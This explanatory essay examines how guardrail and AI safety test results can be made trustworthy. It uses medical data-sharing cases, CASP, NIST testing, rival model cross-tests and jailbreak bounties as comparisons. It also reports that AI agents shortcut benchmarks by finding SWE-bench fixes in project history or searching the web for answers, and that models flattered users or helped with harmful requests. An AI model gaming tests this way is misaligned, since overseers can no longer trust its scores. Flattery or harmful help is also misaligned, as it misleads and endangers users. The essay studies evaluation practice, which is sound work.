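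F5 also published a second result from the same laboratory, which tested its guardrail and web firewall together on about 2,000 attacks and harmless messages. The two products blocked 95% of prompt injection attacks, whereas the guardrail had blocked 99.33% in the larger test. About 5% of attacks got through in one test and 0.7% in the other, a sevenfold difference. Differences in the attacks and the setup may explain the entire gap. F5 deserves credit for publishing both numbers, but a buyer who saw only the 99.33% headline score would expect far fewer attacks to get through than the second test found.

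Companies that engage a laboratory normally pay for the test. If F5 did, the arrangement looks a little like Evolv's, though there is no sign that F5 edited anything. Payment matters because pollution auditors in an Indian experiment reported more accurately when the firms they audited no longer chose and paid them. It also matters for the larger comparison, since a laboratory could have a reason to score a client's product favorably. SecureIQLab's plan affirms that it has no known conflicts of interest in selecting vendors, but that statement does not cover scoring.

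### NSS Labs returns

Phatak now runs a new company called NSS Labs, which calls its predecessor "1.0" and itself "2.0". Its first move into guardrails was a pair of white papers written with Amazon Web Services, F5, Microsoft and others (NSS Labs, 2026). The second paper covers what buyers should ask when choosing a guardrail, and all three named companies sell them.

*Setting the standard* (2026), a blog post by one of F5's product marketing directors, explains the company's involvement. It argues that large vendors see threats and failures that others don't, and describes the result as "Not a vendor pitch". It also says that no broadly accepted, rigorous standards exist for testing whether AI security controls work. F5 announced its 98.36% figure five days later.

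Vendors can have good reasons to help write a standard. They know how their products work, and a standard that ignored this could produce unfair tests. But they can also steer a standard towards what their products already do well, even if they never see the test items. NSS Labs' *AI Security Is Moving Fast. Evaluation Isn't. That's a Problem* says the firm worked with "the major players" in the market to define its test method. That group probably didn't include very small vendors with unusual products.

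NSS Labs released its test method in April and describes it in press releases collected with *Zscaler Zero Trust Exchange Delivers Strong Threat Protection* (2026). The method covers eight areas, including prompt injection, data theft, AI agents' actions and the effect on speed, and uses hundreds of thousands of attack variations. Vendors could comment on the method until 15 May, but they don't see all the test cases in advance. Keysight, the lead partner, builds test environments, so it stands to gain from more testing rather than from the success of a particular guardrail.

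NSS tests each product on the features that its vendor has publicly documented, and does not aim to name a single winner. This is fairer to a specialised product than failing it for tasks it never claimed to do. It also gives vendors some influence over what is tested, because a company that expects to do badly at controlling AI agents can leave that feature out of its documentation. Buyers will have to check which features NSS didn't test, in addition to the scores.

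The June press release about Zscaler, which concerns a broader network security product, shows why it helps to publish counts with percentages. It reports that the product blocked 99.05% of attacks on known software flaws, "311 of 317", but 311 out of 317 is 98.1%. The correct count is probably 314, which matches both the 99.05% and the release's breakdown by severity. The error is small and makes the product look slightly worse, but readers could catch it only because NSS published both figures.

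Outside laboratories sometimes publish results that vendors dislike, and buyers can benefit. NSS Labs' *Cyber Assessment Firm Identifies Evasion Vulnerabilities in Enterprise Firewall Products* reports that Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet publicly acknowledged the results of a firewall test, issued software updates within a couple of weeks, and arranged to have their products retested.

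## What open data has caught and what it has missed

A four-person lab probably can't afford to hire a commercial testing company, but it can publish all its prompts, labels, scores and code in an afternoon. If outsiders can check everything, it may matter less that the builder also ran the test.

The case for open data is strong. A reviewer hired by the lab may be friendly, rushed or new to the subject, whereas open data lets anybody check the work for years, including rivals eager to find a mistake. A lab that knows this has good reason to be careful, because an exposed error could hurt it more than the error ever helped. Open data also suits a lab with little money, because the people who check do most of the work.

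How well open data deters a lab from inflating a score depends on how likely the lab is to be caught. Suppose an inflated score would bring in $50,000 in extra sales, and exposure would cost the lab $500,000. Inflating the score then loses money on average only if the chance of exposure is above 10%. That chance is the probability that somebody examines the files multiplied by the probability that the files reveal the inflation. Medicine has the best evidence on both.

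### Promises to share

Medical journals have pressed researchers to share trial data for years, and most researchers who publish prominent trials now say they will, but outsiders often can't get the data. *Has open data arrived at the British Medical Journal (BMJ)?* (Rowhani-Farid and Barnett, 2016) found that 50 of 157 articles described their data as available, but the two researchers could obtain only seven of those 50 datasets. *Evaluation of Data Sharing* (Danchev, Min and colleagues, 2021) examined articles on 487 trials in three leading journals. Of these, 334 articles included a statement that data would be shared, yet the journals' websites held only two datasets with individual patients' results. Other data may have been available elsewhere.

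Of the 600 highly cited trials that Siena and colleagues examined, 16 had data that anyone could already use, and three had both data and code. Companies alone funded 303 of the trials, and only one of those had available data. But 92% of the 303 had a public protocol, compared with 72% of the other trials, so companies seem much more willing to publish their plans than their data.

Journal policies don't always increase data sharing. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* (Bergeat, Lombard and colleagues, 2022) compared 65 trials from before a major data-sharing policy with 65 from after it and found no association between the policy and actual sharing.

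Authors who make data "available on reasonable request" can decide who may check their work. *Mislabeling and inappropriate analysis*, a critique of a trial that taught farm workers about heat safety, reports that the critics asked for the data the trial's article had offered and didn't get them. The trial's authors instead reran part of the analysis, and two of the three significant effects in one statistical model disappeared. The critics still couldn't tell what software the authors had used or whether the new analysis was right.

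A small AI lab can avoid all this by posting its files on the day it announces its result.

### When the data arrive

In *Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals* (2018), Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues tested the policies of The BMJ and PLOS Medicine, which make data sharing a condition of publishing a trial. They decided beforehand that an effective policy should produce data for more than 80% of trials, then requested data from 37. They received data for 19, but two datasets lacked information needed for a reanalysis, which left 17 (46%). Nine teams never replied or stopped replying, and six refused. Another team wanted £607 to cover the cost of preparing its data.

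The 17 usable datasets were reassuring. Naudet's team fully reproduced the main results of 14 trials and found minor discrepancies in two others that didn't affect the conclusions. The remaining article didn't explain its methods well enough for anyone to repeat them.

One of the two discrepancies was in a trial of a brief therapy for people who had attempted suicide. Naudet's team read the code and found that it treated repeated attempts by one patient as separate observations, contrary to the paper's description of the analysis. Correcting this made almost no difference, and the therapy still appeared to reduce the rate of further attempts by 83%.

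Finding no contradictions in 16 trials is weaker evidence than it sounds. If one published trial in six had a wrong main result, a sample of 16 would still contain none about 5% of the time. Authors who are confident in their results may also be more willing to share their data. The biggest limitation, which Naudet and colleagues acknowledge, is that they mostly received cleaned data. Someone had already decided which patients to include and how to classify their outcomes, and repeating a published calculation won't reveal whether those decisions were sound.

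*Reanalyses of randomized clinical trial data* (Ebrahim and colleagues, 2014) found 37 published reanalyses, of which 13 (35%) reached a different conclusion from the original trial about which patients, or how many, doctors should treat. That 35% can't be read as the error rate for all trials, because researchers are more likely to reanalyse a trial if they already doubt it or have a new idea about it, and a reanalysis that confirms the original is hard to publish. Many of the 37 also addressed a slightly different question, since 18 used other statistical methods and 12 defined or measured the outcome differently.

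Only five of the 37 reanalyses came from entirely independent authors. Nine of the 13 changed conclusions were that doctors should treat more patients. The search covered all of MEDLINE, a huge index of medical research, up to March 2014, but found only two cases of independent teams checking a trial with publicly available data. Others may have checked trials, found nothing wrong and published nothing. Even so, the chance that someone will look at any particular dataset seems to be far below the 10% in the example.

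Reanalysts find more to disagree with when they start from an earlier stage of the data. *Assessing the reproducibility of American College of Surgeons National Surgical Quality Improvement Program (ACS-NSQIP) arthroplasty studies* reanalysed 11 joint replacement studies that used the same surgical registry. The conclusions changed in seven of them, and 34 of 268 risk estimates switched from harmful to protective or the reverse. In one study, the number of patients differed from the original by almost half. Much of the disagreement probably came from choosing which patients in the registry to count, a choice that had already been made in most of Naudet's datasets.

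### Study 329

The best-known reanalysis of a company's trial concerns Study 329, which tested the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in 275 adolescents in the 1990s. The manufacturer, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), compared paroxetine with a placebo and an older drug, imipramine. A 2001 article concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective for this age group. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalyzed the trial using the company's files and concluded that paroxetine was neither safe nor effective for them.

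Le Noury's team found no discrepancies between its own efficacy figures and those in GSK's internal report. On the main depression scale, patients improved by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with a placebo. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and it fell well short of the four points that the protocol had set as meaningful. The only significant results in the original article came from four outcomes that the protocol didn't mention. GSK's internal report said these outcomes came from a plan written about two months before the researchers learned who had taken which drug, but GSK never produced that plan, despite repeated requests.

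The internal report covered 28 measures, compared each of the two drugs with the placebo, and handled dropouts in two ways, which makes 112 comparisons. Even if neither drug did anything, about five or six would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The 2001 article listed eight measures. A reader could discover this difference from the protocol and the internal report, without seeing any patient records.

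The patients' records mattered more for the drug's harms. The table shows how many patients in each group had suicidal or self-injurious episodes.

| Source | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2001 article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| The company's internal report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| The 2015 reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The company had mostly filed these episodes under "emotional lability", a label that few readers would connect with suicide. Chance could easily explain a difference of 5 to 1 between groups of this size, but 11 to 2 is much harder to attribute to chance. The reanalysis found more episodes partly because it also counted those that occurred while patients were coming off the drug. Le Noury and colleagues admit that someone else might classify several cases differently, and they ran no significance tests on harms.

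They were not neutral either, and they acknowledge that doubts about the original article had brought some of them together. To limit any bias, they classified the events without knowing which drug each patient had taken, and they made their data available to others. GSK maintained that the article reflected the "honestly-held views" of its authors and was not misleading.

Even after GSK agreed to give access, the case records were hard to use. The company supplied about 77,000 pages through a remote desktop so awkward that, in practice, only one person could do the work. Reading everything at two minutes a page would take about 2,600 hours. The team checked the records of 93 patients, chosen because they had left the study or become suicidal, and found that 50 adverse events were missing from the company's listings and that at least 1,000 pages were missing too.

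Exposure then had little consequence for the publisher. The journal took no formal action until 30 September 2025, when it issued an expression of concern, a warning to readers that falls short of a retraction. That was ten years after the reanalysis and three weeks after a lawyer sued the journal's owner and publisher, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). The journal didn't say in the notice what the concerns were. A judge has since dismissed the suit, Retraction Watch reported.

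In 2012, GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included promoting Paxil for adolescents. But that was three years before the reanalysis, so open data can't have brought about the penalty. Exposure might hurt a small AI lab more than a large drug company or an established journal, because the lab's reputation rests on one or two products. It might also hurt the lab less, if its customers never hear about it.

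### What 160,000 pages couldn't settle

Many governments stockpiled Roche's flu drug Tamiflu (oseltamivir) in case of a pandemic. According to Cochrane, journal articles described only a small percentage of the research on it and similar drugs, so Cochrane reviewers sought the manufacturers' full internal reports. The BMJ's *Cochrane review questions effectiveness of neuraminidase inhibitors* describes a four-and-a-half-year battle with Roche and GSK, which makes a similar drug, Relenza. The reviewers eventually obtained more than 160,000 pages.

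*Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) reports that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3. The drug had no significant effect on hospital admissions, and it caused nausea in about one adult in 28.

Even with full disclosure, the reviewers could not determine whether the drug prevents pneumonia, because none of the trials had defined pneumonia or measured it properly. The drug seemed to prevent one case for every 100 adults treated, but those cases were unverified, and five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form showed no significant effect.

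Disclosure didn't end the argument about hospital admissions either. Roche called the review's methods "often unclear and inappropriate", according to Pulse's *Gold standard review casts further doubt on benefit of antivirals for flu*. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention continued to recommend the drug, according to a timeline by CEBM, Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine. The following year, in *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults*, Dobson, Whitley and colleagues (2015) analysed individual patients' data from Roche's trials and concluded that Tamiflu did reduce admissions among people who really had flu. Roche supplied the data and paid for the work through a foundation, but neither Roche nor the foundation had any role in the analysis, according to the acknowledgements reproduced by CEBM (2015).

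The two teams disagreed mainly about whom to count. Jefferson's team counted everyone who had taken part, while Dobson's result on admissions came from patients with confirmed infections. One reason to count only infected patients is that the drug can't cure flu in someone who doesn't have it. But Jefferson's team found that patients on Tamiflu were less likely to show the rise in antibodies that doctors use to confirm an infection. If so, leaving out the unconfirmed cases could remove different kinds of patients from the treatment and control groups and bias the comparison.

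Later evidence favours the sceptics. A review of 15 trials in infected outpatients found no association between Tamiflu and fewer hospital admissions, according to I.M. Matters' *Oseltamivir didn't reduce hospitalization risk from influenza, did have adverse effects* (2023).

Open data stopped Roche from deciding alone what its trials meant, which is an achievement. But experts with the full record still disagreed about what the trials meant, much as security vendors drew conflicting conclusions from MITRE's open results.

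### Reading the logs of AI agents

In AI, outsiders have found mistakes by reading logs that record each step an agent took during a test, while a final score shows only whether the agent passed.

SWE-bench, a popular benchmark, asks agents to repair real faults in public software projects. Each task gives the agent a copy of the project from before its developers fixed the fault. In September 2025, researchers at Meta reported that some copies also contained the project's later history, including the fix. An agent could find the fix with an ordinary command for listing past changes, and the logs record a few agents doing so. The benchmark's maintainers thought this had affected only a small share of runs, and they began removing the later history.

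Outsiders could prove what had happened because the logs were available. But SWE-bench had been public for almost two years by then, and few AI tests get as much attention. A flaw in a four-person lab's test files could easily go unnoticed for longer.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project led by researchers at Princeton, ran 21,730 tests across nine models and nine benchmarks. The published logs contain about 2.5 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and would take one person about 60 years to read full-time. To make up for the shortage of readers, the team used language models to help inspect the logs. The team found agents that searched the web for the benchmark instead of solving the task, and agents that used the wrong credit card when booking a flight.

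Language models could therefore greatly raise the chance that a lab's files are examined. A model could have gone through all the Study 329 records in the time one researcher needed for a few patients, although a person would still have to confirm what it found. But language models also make papers and test results easier to produce, so there is more to check, and even a model that reads a log perfectly can't identify what the builder left out of it.

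Published figures alone can sometimes show a reader what to check. Yang reports that AgentTrust, a tool for screening agents' actions, gave the right verdict on 95% of its 300 main test cases but assigned the right level of risk in only 73.7%. It therefore misjudged the risk in at least 64 of the cases where its verdict was right. This may be harmless, since a tool should block a dangerous command whether it rates the danger "high" or "critical", but some of those verdicts may have been right by luck. An outsider can check them using Yang's public code and test cases.

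### What the four-person lab's files would reveal

If the four-person lab published its 2,000 prompts, their labels, the filter's score for each one, its code and a log of its test runs, readers could see some of the lab's choices much more clearly than others.

| What the lab did | What a careful outsider could find |
|---|---|
| Added up the results wrongly | The error, within minutes |
| Used 800 familiar attacks and 200 new ones | Most of the familiar ones, by searching public collections |
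| Relabelled 15 misses as harmless | The doubtful labels, if the outsider reads those prompts |
| Picked a convenient threshold | The results at every other threshold |
| Ran rival filters at poor settings | The settings, if the lab published them |
| Tested five sets and published the best | The other four, if they are in the log |
| Dropped a poor result in Portuguese | That there are no Portuguese prompts, but not that the lab tried any |
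| Never thought of some kind of attack | Nothing, unless the outsider thinks of it |

An outsider who spends 30 seconds on each label can check 200 randomly chosen prompts in under two hours. If 5% of all the labels are wrong, the sample will contain about ten bad ones and will almost certainly contain at least one. But the relabelled misses make up only 15 of the 2,000 prompts, so a sample of 200 would include one or two of them on average, and about one time in five it would include none. The lab could make them easy to find by publishing every label change with the reasons for it. If the lab had deleted the 15 prompts instead of relabelling them, nobody could find them.

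The threshold is easier to check because an outsider needs only the scores. They could choose the best threshold on half the prompts, apply it to the other half, and see how much worse the filter does there. They couldn't tell whether the lab picked 0.5 before or after seeing the results, but they would know how much the choice mattered.

Tests that the lab ran but left out are much harder to catch. The weaker filter from the earlier example truly catches 80% of attacks but scores 94% on the best of ten test sets. If the lab publishes only that set, with every prompt and score, anyone who reanalyses the data will also get 94%. Each successful check will make the figure look more reliable, although it is still 14 points too high. The log would help only if the lab had started it before the first test and recorded everything, since a lab could otherwise run ten tests, delete nine, and then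 start a detailed log.

A replication would be much better than a reanalysis at exposing this kind of fault. Someone with access to the filter could write new attacks of ordinary difficulty and would probably find a detection rate near 80%. A free trial account may therefore be more useful here than a complete set of test data.

Attacks that the testers didn't imagine are the AI equivalent of Tamiflu's undefined pneumonia. If all 1,000 attacks are single messages, the files can't show how the filter handles an attacker who splits a request across twenty harmless-looking messages. Publishing the prompts helps a little, because readers who know about that kind of attack will notice that it's missing, which they couldn't do from the 97% figure alone.

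### Data that a lab shouldn't publish

Some of the most informative test data would be dangerous to release. A list of attacks that get past a widely used filter would show attackers what to do. Prompts about making a pathogen could be harmful on their own, and more so alongside answers from a model that failed to refuse. Real conversations with people in distress raise a privacy problem that removing names doesn't solve. Three of the 19 datasets that Naudet and colleagues received still contained patients' birthdates.

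A lab can publish part of the evidence. It could release all the harmless prompts, so that anyone could check the false alarm rate. For the attacks, it could release only the number of each type and the filter's score on each one. Outsiders could then recount the results and try other thresholds, but they would have to take the lab's word that the attacks were realistic and correctly labelled.

The lab could also publish a cryptographic hash of the secret file before running the test. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing even one letter of the file changes the code. Anyone who is later shown the file can use the hash to confirm that the file hasn't changed. The hash doesn't prove that the test was any good, and a lab could register hashes for ten files and later mention only one.

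A lab could also delay releasing its successful attacks until an updated filter blocks them, just as security researchers often keep a weakness secret until the maker has had time to fix it. This works for attacks that depend on a quirk of one filter, but not for dangerous knowledge, which stays dangerous after the update.

The remaining option is to let a few people see the files under supervision, as GSK did with its remote desktop. This protects the data but loses much of the appeal of openness, because the lab decides who can check its work and how easily they can do it.

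## Fields that took one role away from the builder

A lab that can't afford an outside review can still give up some control over a test. Researchers in several fields have handed one decision to someone else, such as what to measure or who holds the test items, and left the rest of the work with the builder.

### Fixing the plan in advance

In 2000, the US government opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register where researchers state what a trial is meant to measure. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large heart trials from before and after 2000. All were funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute and tested drugs or supplements. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was registered before publication, and 17 of them (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 later trials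 were registered, and only two (8%) found a significant benefit.

Twelve of the later 25 trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers had been free to call that measure the main outcome, about half of the later trials could have reported a success, close to the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop. Registration began for all the trials at the same point, around 2000, so anything else that changed around then could be responsible. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Tougher comparison treatments are an unlikely cause, because about 60% of trials in each period used a placebo.

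The earlier trials more often measured intermediate outcomes, such as blood pressure or artery width, but this doesn't explain much either. Among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, the paper's tables show a benefit in seven of 14 before 2000 and one of 21 afterwards. The dates are a bigger problem for the registration theory. Eighteen of the 25 later trials were first funded before the register opened, so they must have registered after they began. Registration could have stopped those researchers from switching outcomes at the end, but it can't have shaped their original plans. In cancer research, *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new drugs were as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones.

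Psychologists have gone further with registered reports. Before the researchers collect any data, a journal reviews their plan for the study and agrees to publish the result, whatever it is. Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers and recorded whether the first hypothesis in each was supported. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) summarises that study and others, and adds a comparison of 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered.

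| Comparison | Positive results without a registered plan | Positive results with one |
|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues: registered reports only | 96% | 44% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz: registered reports and ordinary preregistration | 79% | 64% |
| Van den Akker and colleagues: ordinary preregistration only | 68% | 69% |

The gap shrinks as registered reports make up less of the sample, and disappears without them. One explanation is that the journal's promise to publish matters more than the preregistered plan, because a researcher who has only preregistered a study can still leave a disappointing result unpublished.

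The three rows aren't strictly comparable. Scheel's team counted partial support for one hypothesis as positive, while van den Akker and colleagues counted results for every hypothesis they could find, including minor ones. The preregistered studies in van den Akker's sample were also larger (a median of 216 participants against 116), which makes a real effect easier to detect, although adjusting for size didn't change the result. Researchers may also choose registered reports for ideas they doubt. More than half of the registered reports in Scheel's sample were replications, but even those that weren't had positive results only half the time.

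A registered plan also does little if nobody checks the published trial against it. For six weeks in late 2015, *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial in five leading medical journals against its protocol or registry entry. All five journals endorsed a guideline that requires authors to report every planned outcome and declare any changes, but 58 of the 67 trials (87%) broke it. Authors reported only 55% of planned secondary outcomes correctly and added 365 outcomes without declaring them, more than five per trial.

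The 87% includes many small breaches. Authors reported 76% of the main outcomes correctly, and 13 of the 67 trials left out at least one. The team also didn't judge whether a change made a treatment look better.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all of theirs. These two journals had the best records on main outcomes (96% and 82% correct), so their editors may have thought the remaining discrepancies were too minor to print. But some editors also misunderstood the guideline they had endorsed. The team took between one and seven hours to check each trial, which is more than most readers will spend.

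A plan registered by the four-person lab would therefore be more useful if the lab also promised to publish by a set date and asked somebody to compare the plan with the announcement.

### Letting others hold the test

Biologists who predict the shapes of proteins don't choose their own test items. Since 1994, they have taken part every two years in CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, describe how it works:

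1. Laboratories that have worked out a protein's structure, but haven't released it, tell the organisers.
2. The organisers publish the protein's sequence, which is the order of its building blocks.
3. Competing groups predict the structure from the sequence and send in their models.
4. Independent assessors score the models against the real structure without knowing who made them.
5. The assessors publish a ranking and discuss which methods worked.

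Groups in CASP can't tune their methods to the answers, because the answers aren't public. CASP penalises groups for skipping proteins, so a group can't do well by entering only the easy ones. MITRE's security tests have no similar penalty for vendors that don't take part.

The contest has been a good measure of both failure and success. Progress had largely stalled by 2014, according to *AlphaFold developers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper*, though the inventors of each new method could still have found some test on which it beat the old ones. When DeepMind's AlphaFold2 did far better than its rivals in 2020, biologists had little reason to suspect that the company had picked flattering examples. By the 2024 round, the field got the overall fold of every single-protein target right.

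CASP depends on the goodwill of outside laboratories, which offer it structures they have not yet published. According to *Protein target highlights in CASP15*, they offered 103 for the 2022 round, and the organisers could assess 93 of them. CASP also has an advantage over guardrail tests because experiments supply the right answers. In a guardrail test, somebody has to decide whether a request, such as a question about locks, is harmful.

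The DREAM challenges use a similar approach for medical software, including cases where privacy rules forbid the organisers to share the test data. Gustavo Stolovitzky, who co-wrote the 2011 article on the self-assessment trap, is one of the people behind them. *Reproducible biomedical benchmarking in the cloud* (Ellrott, Buchanan and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure, called "model to data". Each team packs its program, with everything it needs to run, into one file and sends it to the organisers, who run it on hidden data on their own computers and return the scores.

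In DREAM's mammography challenge, 57 teams submitted 310 models for detecting breast cancer in X-ray images. None of the teams could download the main collection of about 640,000 images, and the organisers inspected the models' log files in case they leaked patients' data. In the results, published in 2020, the best model wrongly flagged about 34% of healthy women when set to catch as many cancers as American radiologists did, compared with 9.5% for the radiologists. Combining several models with the radiologists' judgement did slightly better than the radiologists alone.

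Even when test data are hidden, a team can gradually adapt to them by submitting many versions and keeping whatever raises its score. A later challenge on premature birth allowed each team only five submissions and counted the best one (*Microbiome preterm birth DREAM challenge*). The cap limits the problem, but if the final ranking uses the same data, teams still get a little of the advantage that a lab gets from publishing the best of several tests.

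Face recognition is the closest precedent for guardrails. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests commercial programs that check whether two photographs show the same person. A vendor submits a compiled program that fits NIST's interface. NIST runs it on photographs the vendor hasn't seen, such as visa pictures and police mugshots, and publishes the error rates under the vendor's name. NIST also compares programs at the same false match rate, so vendors can't gain by choosing a convenient threshold.

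NIST can use its sealed photographs to test for problems that vendors would rather not examine. In 2019, it tested 189 face recognition programs from 99 developers and found that many produced far more false matches for some demographic groups than for others, often 10 to 100 times as many. NIST's results later helped the FTC challenge IntelliVision, which had advertised face recognition software with "zero gender or racial bias". The FTC objected in 2024 that the company's programs weren't among the hundred best in NIST's tests for error rates across demographic groups, and IntelliVision settled.

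A vendor can send NIST a prototype that differs from the product it sells, much as Meta entered a customised model on Chatbot Arena. NIST also has public funding and a huge stock of photographs of people whose identities are known. Nobody yet runs an equivalent public testing service for guardrails.

### Exchanging tests between rivals

Two builders can also test each other's products. In summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and both published their findings in August. They switched off some safeguards external to the models for the tests, so the results apply to the models and not the complete products.

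OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The Claude models were the best of those tested at obeying their standing instructions when a user tried to override them, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o3. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. On questions designed to provoke made-up answers, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models refused less often and gave more made-up answers.

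Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 might be open to misuse, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. All the models except o3 flattered users to some degree. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) adds that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely to help with harmful requests, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

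The results are most believable where a company's own test favoured its rival. OpenAI also corrected errors by its automatic grader in one jailbreak test. With those errors corrected, the Claude models did about as well as o3. The correction is a good sign, because builders often fail to look for such errors when a competitor scores badly.

But a rival's test isn't necessarily a hard one. For one set of conversations, OpenAI tested Claude with attacks its testers had already found to work on particular models. Attacks chosen because they beat one model usually do less well against another, so this test probably made Claude look more robust than it was, as OpenAI more or less acknowledges. Similarly, if two guardrail vendors swapped lists of the prompts that had fooled their own filters, each filter would look better on the other's list than it should.

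The exchange also did the companies little harm. OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the findings came out, so it could describe several of the weaknesses as partly fixed. Each company could also expect a harsh report to provoke one in return, which gave it a reason to be lenient, although there is no evidence that either was.

OpenAI and Anthropic tried to arrange another exchange of tests in 2026, The Information reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. According to a Chinese summary of that story, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the proposed contract covered only models already on sale, and both sides promised not to keep the other's data. The companies reportedly abandoned the deal, for unknown reasons. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, speculates that lawyers would worry about liability, since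 a company that releases a model after a rival's written warning has left evidence that it knew of the risk. The same worry would apply to any outside test that finds something serious.

Small labs could do this more easily because they can swap filters without much legal work. Three labs could form a ring in which A tests B, B tests C and C tests A, which would make it harder for any two to trade favours. All three would still have a common interest in making small labs look good.

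### Paying for disproof

A builder can also offer money to anyone who proves a claim wrong. Software companies have long paid such bounties for security flaws. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) found that Google had paid about $580,000 over three years for 501 flaws in Chrome, or about $1,200 each, and that Mozilla had paid about $570,000 for 190 flaws in Firefox. Outsiders who claimed these rewards found roughly a quarter of the security flaws that each company fixed and announced, so bounties do find flaws that a builder's own staff miss.

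Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017) studied 35 public bounty programmes and found that each hunter's chance of discovering another flaw fell quickly after the first few. A programme therefore depends on attracting new hunters, and newly launched programmes tend to draw them away from older ones. A small lab's bounty might attract hunters for only a week, or might not attract any.

Anthropic ran two bounties on versions of the same guardrails, with very different results. In the first, it invited security experts to attack a prototype that screened what went into and came out of Claude. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that would get answers to all ten of its forbidden questions. The 183 people who took part spent more than 3,000 hours on it and found none, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported in February 2025. That month, Anthropic opened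 a newer version to the public for a week, with eight questions. Of the 339 people who took part, four got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

The larger crowd may have included better attackers, but the guardrail had also changed. The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, and a filter that blocks more of everything is harder to get past. Either way, the statement that experts had failed to break the prototype in 3,000 hours was a poor guide to how well the next version would resist attack.

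A bounty can't produce a detection rate, because nobody counts the failed attempts. An unclaimed prize is also weak evidence of safety if the prize was too small. Suppose an expert who earns $800 a day has a one-in-five chance of breaking a filter for each day of work. Breaking it would take five days on average, or $4,000 of the expert's time, so a smaller prize isn't worth pursuing. A lab that offered $200 could still truthfully advertise that nobody had claimed it. The lab also decides which reports deserve payment, unless it names an outside judge beforehand.

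### A cheap protocol for the four-person lab

The four-person lab could combine these measures in a test that takes an outsider about a week. The outsider might be a researcher at another small lab or a freelance security tester.

| Step | What the lab can no longer do | What the lab can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The lab freezes the filter and writes a plan, then publishes a hash of each | Change the filter, threshold or scoring rules after seeing the results | Register several filters or plans and mention only one |
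| The outsider writes and labels 300 new attack prompts | Choose familiar attacks or relabel the misses | Choose the outsider |
| The outsider runs the frozen filter on them once | Patch the filter and retest it | Run the whole protocol again later |
| Both publish the plan, prompts, labels and scores by an agreed date | Keep a bad result quiet | Quote only the best part in advertisements |

The plan should give the threshold, the kinds of attack, what counts as harmful and what happens if the program crashes halfway. The outsider shouldn't send the lab any prompts until the test is over. After publication, a small bounty judged by the outsider could be used to find kinds of attack that the 300 prompts left out.

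A hash proves that the lab had a particular file by the date it published the hash, because changing even one setting in the file would change the hash. With a modern method such as SHA-256, it is practically impossible to make a different file with the same hash. The lab should publish the hash somewhere that records the date and that the lab can't edit, such as a public preregistration site.

The hash doesn't prove that customers get the same filter. If the filter runs on the lab's own servers, the hash proves nothing about it, because the outsider can't see which version is running. The lab should therefore give the outsider the file itself, as vendors do with NIST.

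Suppose the filter catches 270 of the 300 attacks, or 90%. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/300), or about 3.4 percentage points, so the range is roughly 87% to 93%. That is precise enough to be useful, because a filter that truly caught 97% of such attacks would almost never score as low as 90%. Halving the margin would take four times as many prompts, or 1,200.

The 3.4-point margin accounts only for chance in which prompts this outsider wrote. Another outsider might write harder ones. If difficulty varies between writers as much as it varied between test sets in the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 8 points, the margin grows to about 16 points. Hiring three outsiders to write 100 prompts each would cut it to about 10 points with the same total number of prompts, so a lab with a fixed budget should pay for more writers before more prompts.

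The test also needs harmless prompts to measure false alarms. Three hundred would be too few to check a false alarm rate of 1%, because even if the filter flagged none, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Harmless prompts are much easier to collect than attacks, so the outsider could use several thousand ordinary messages.

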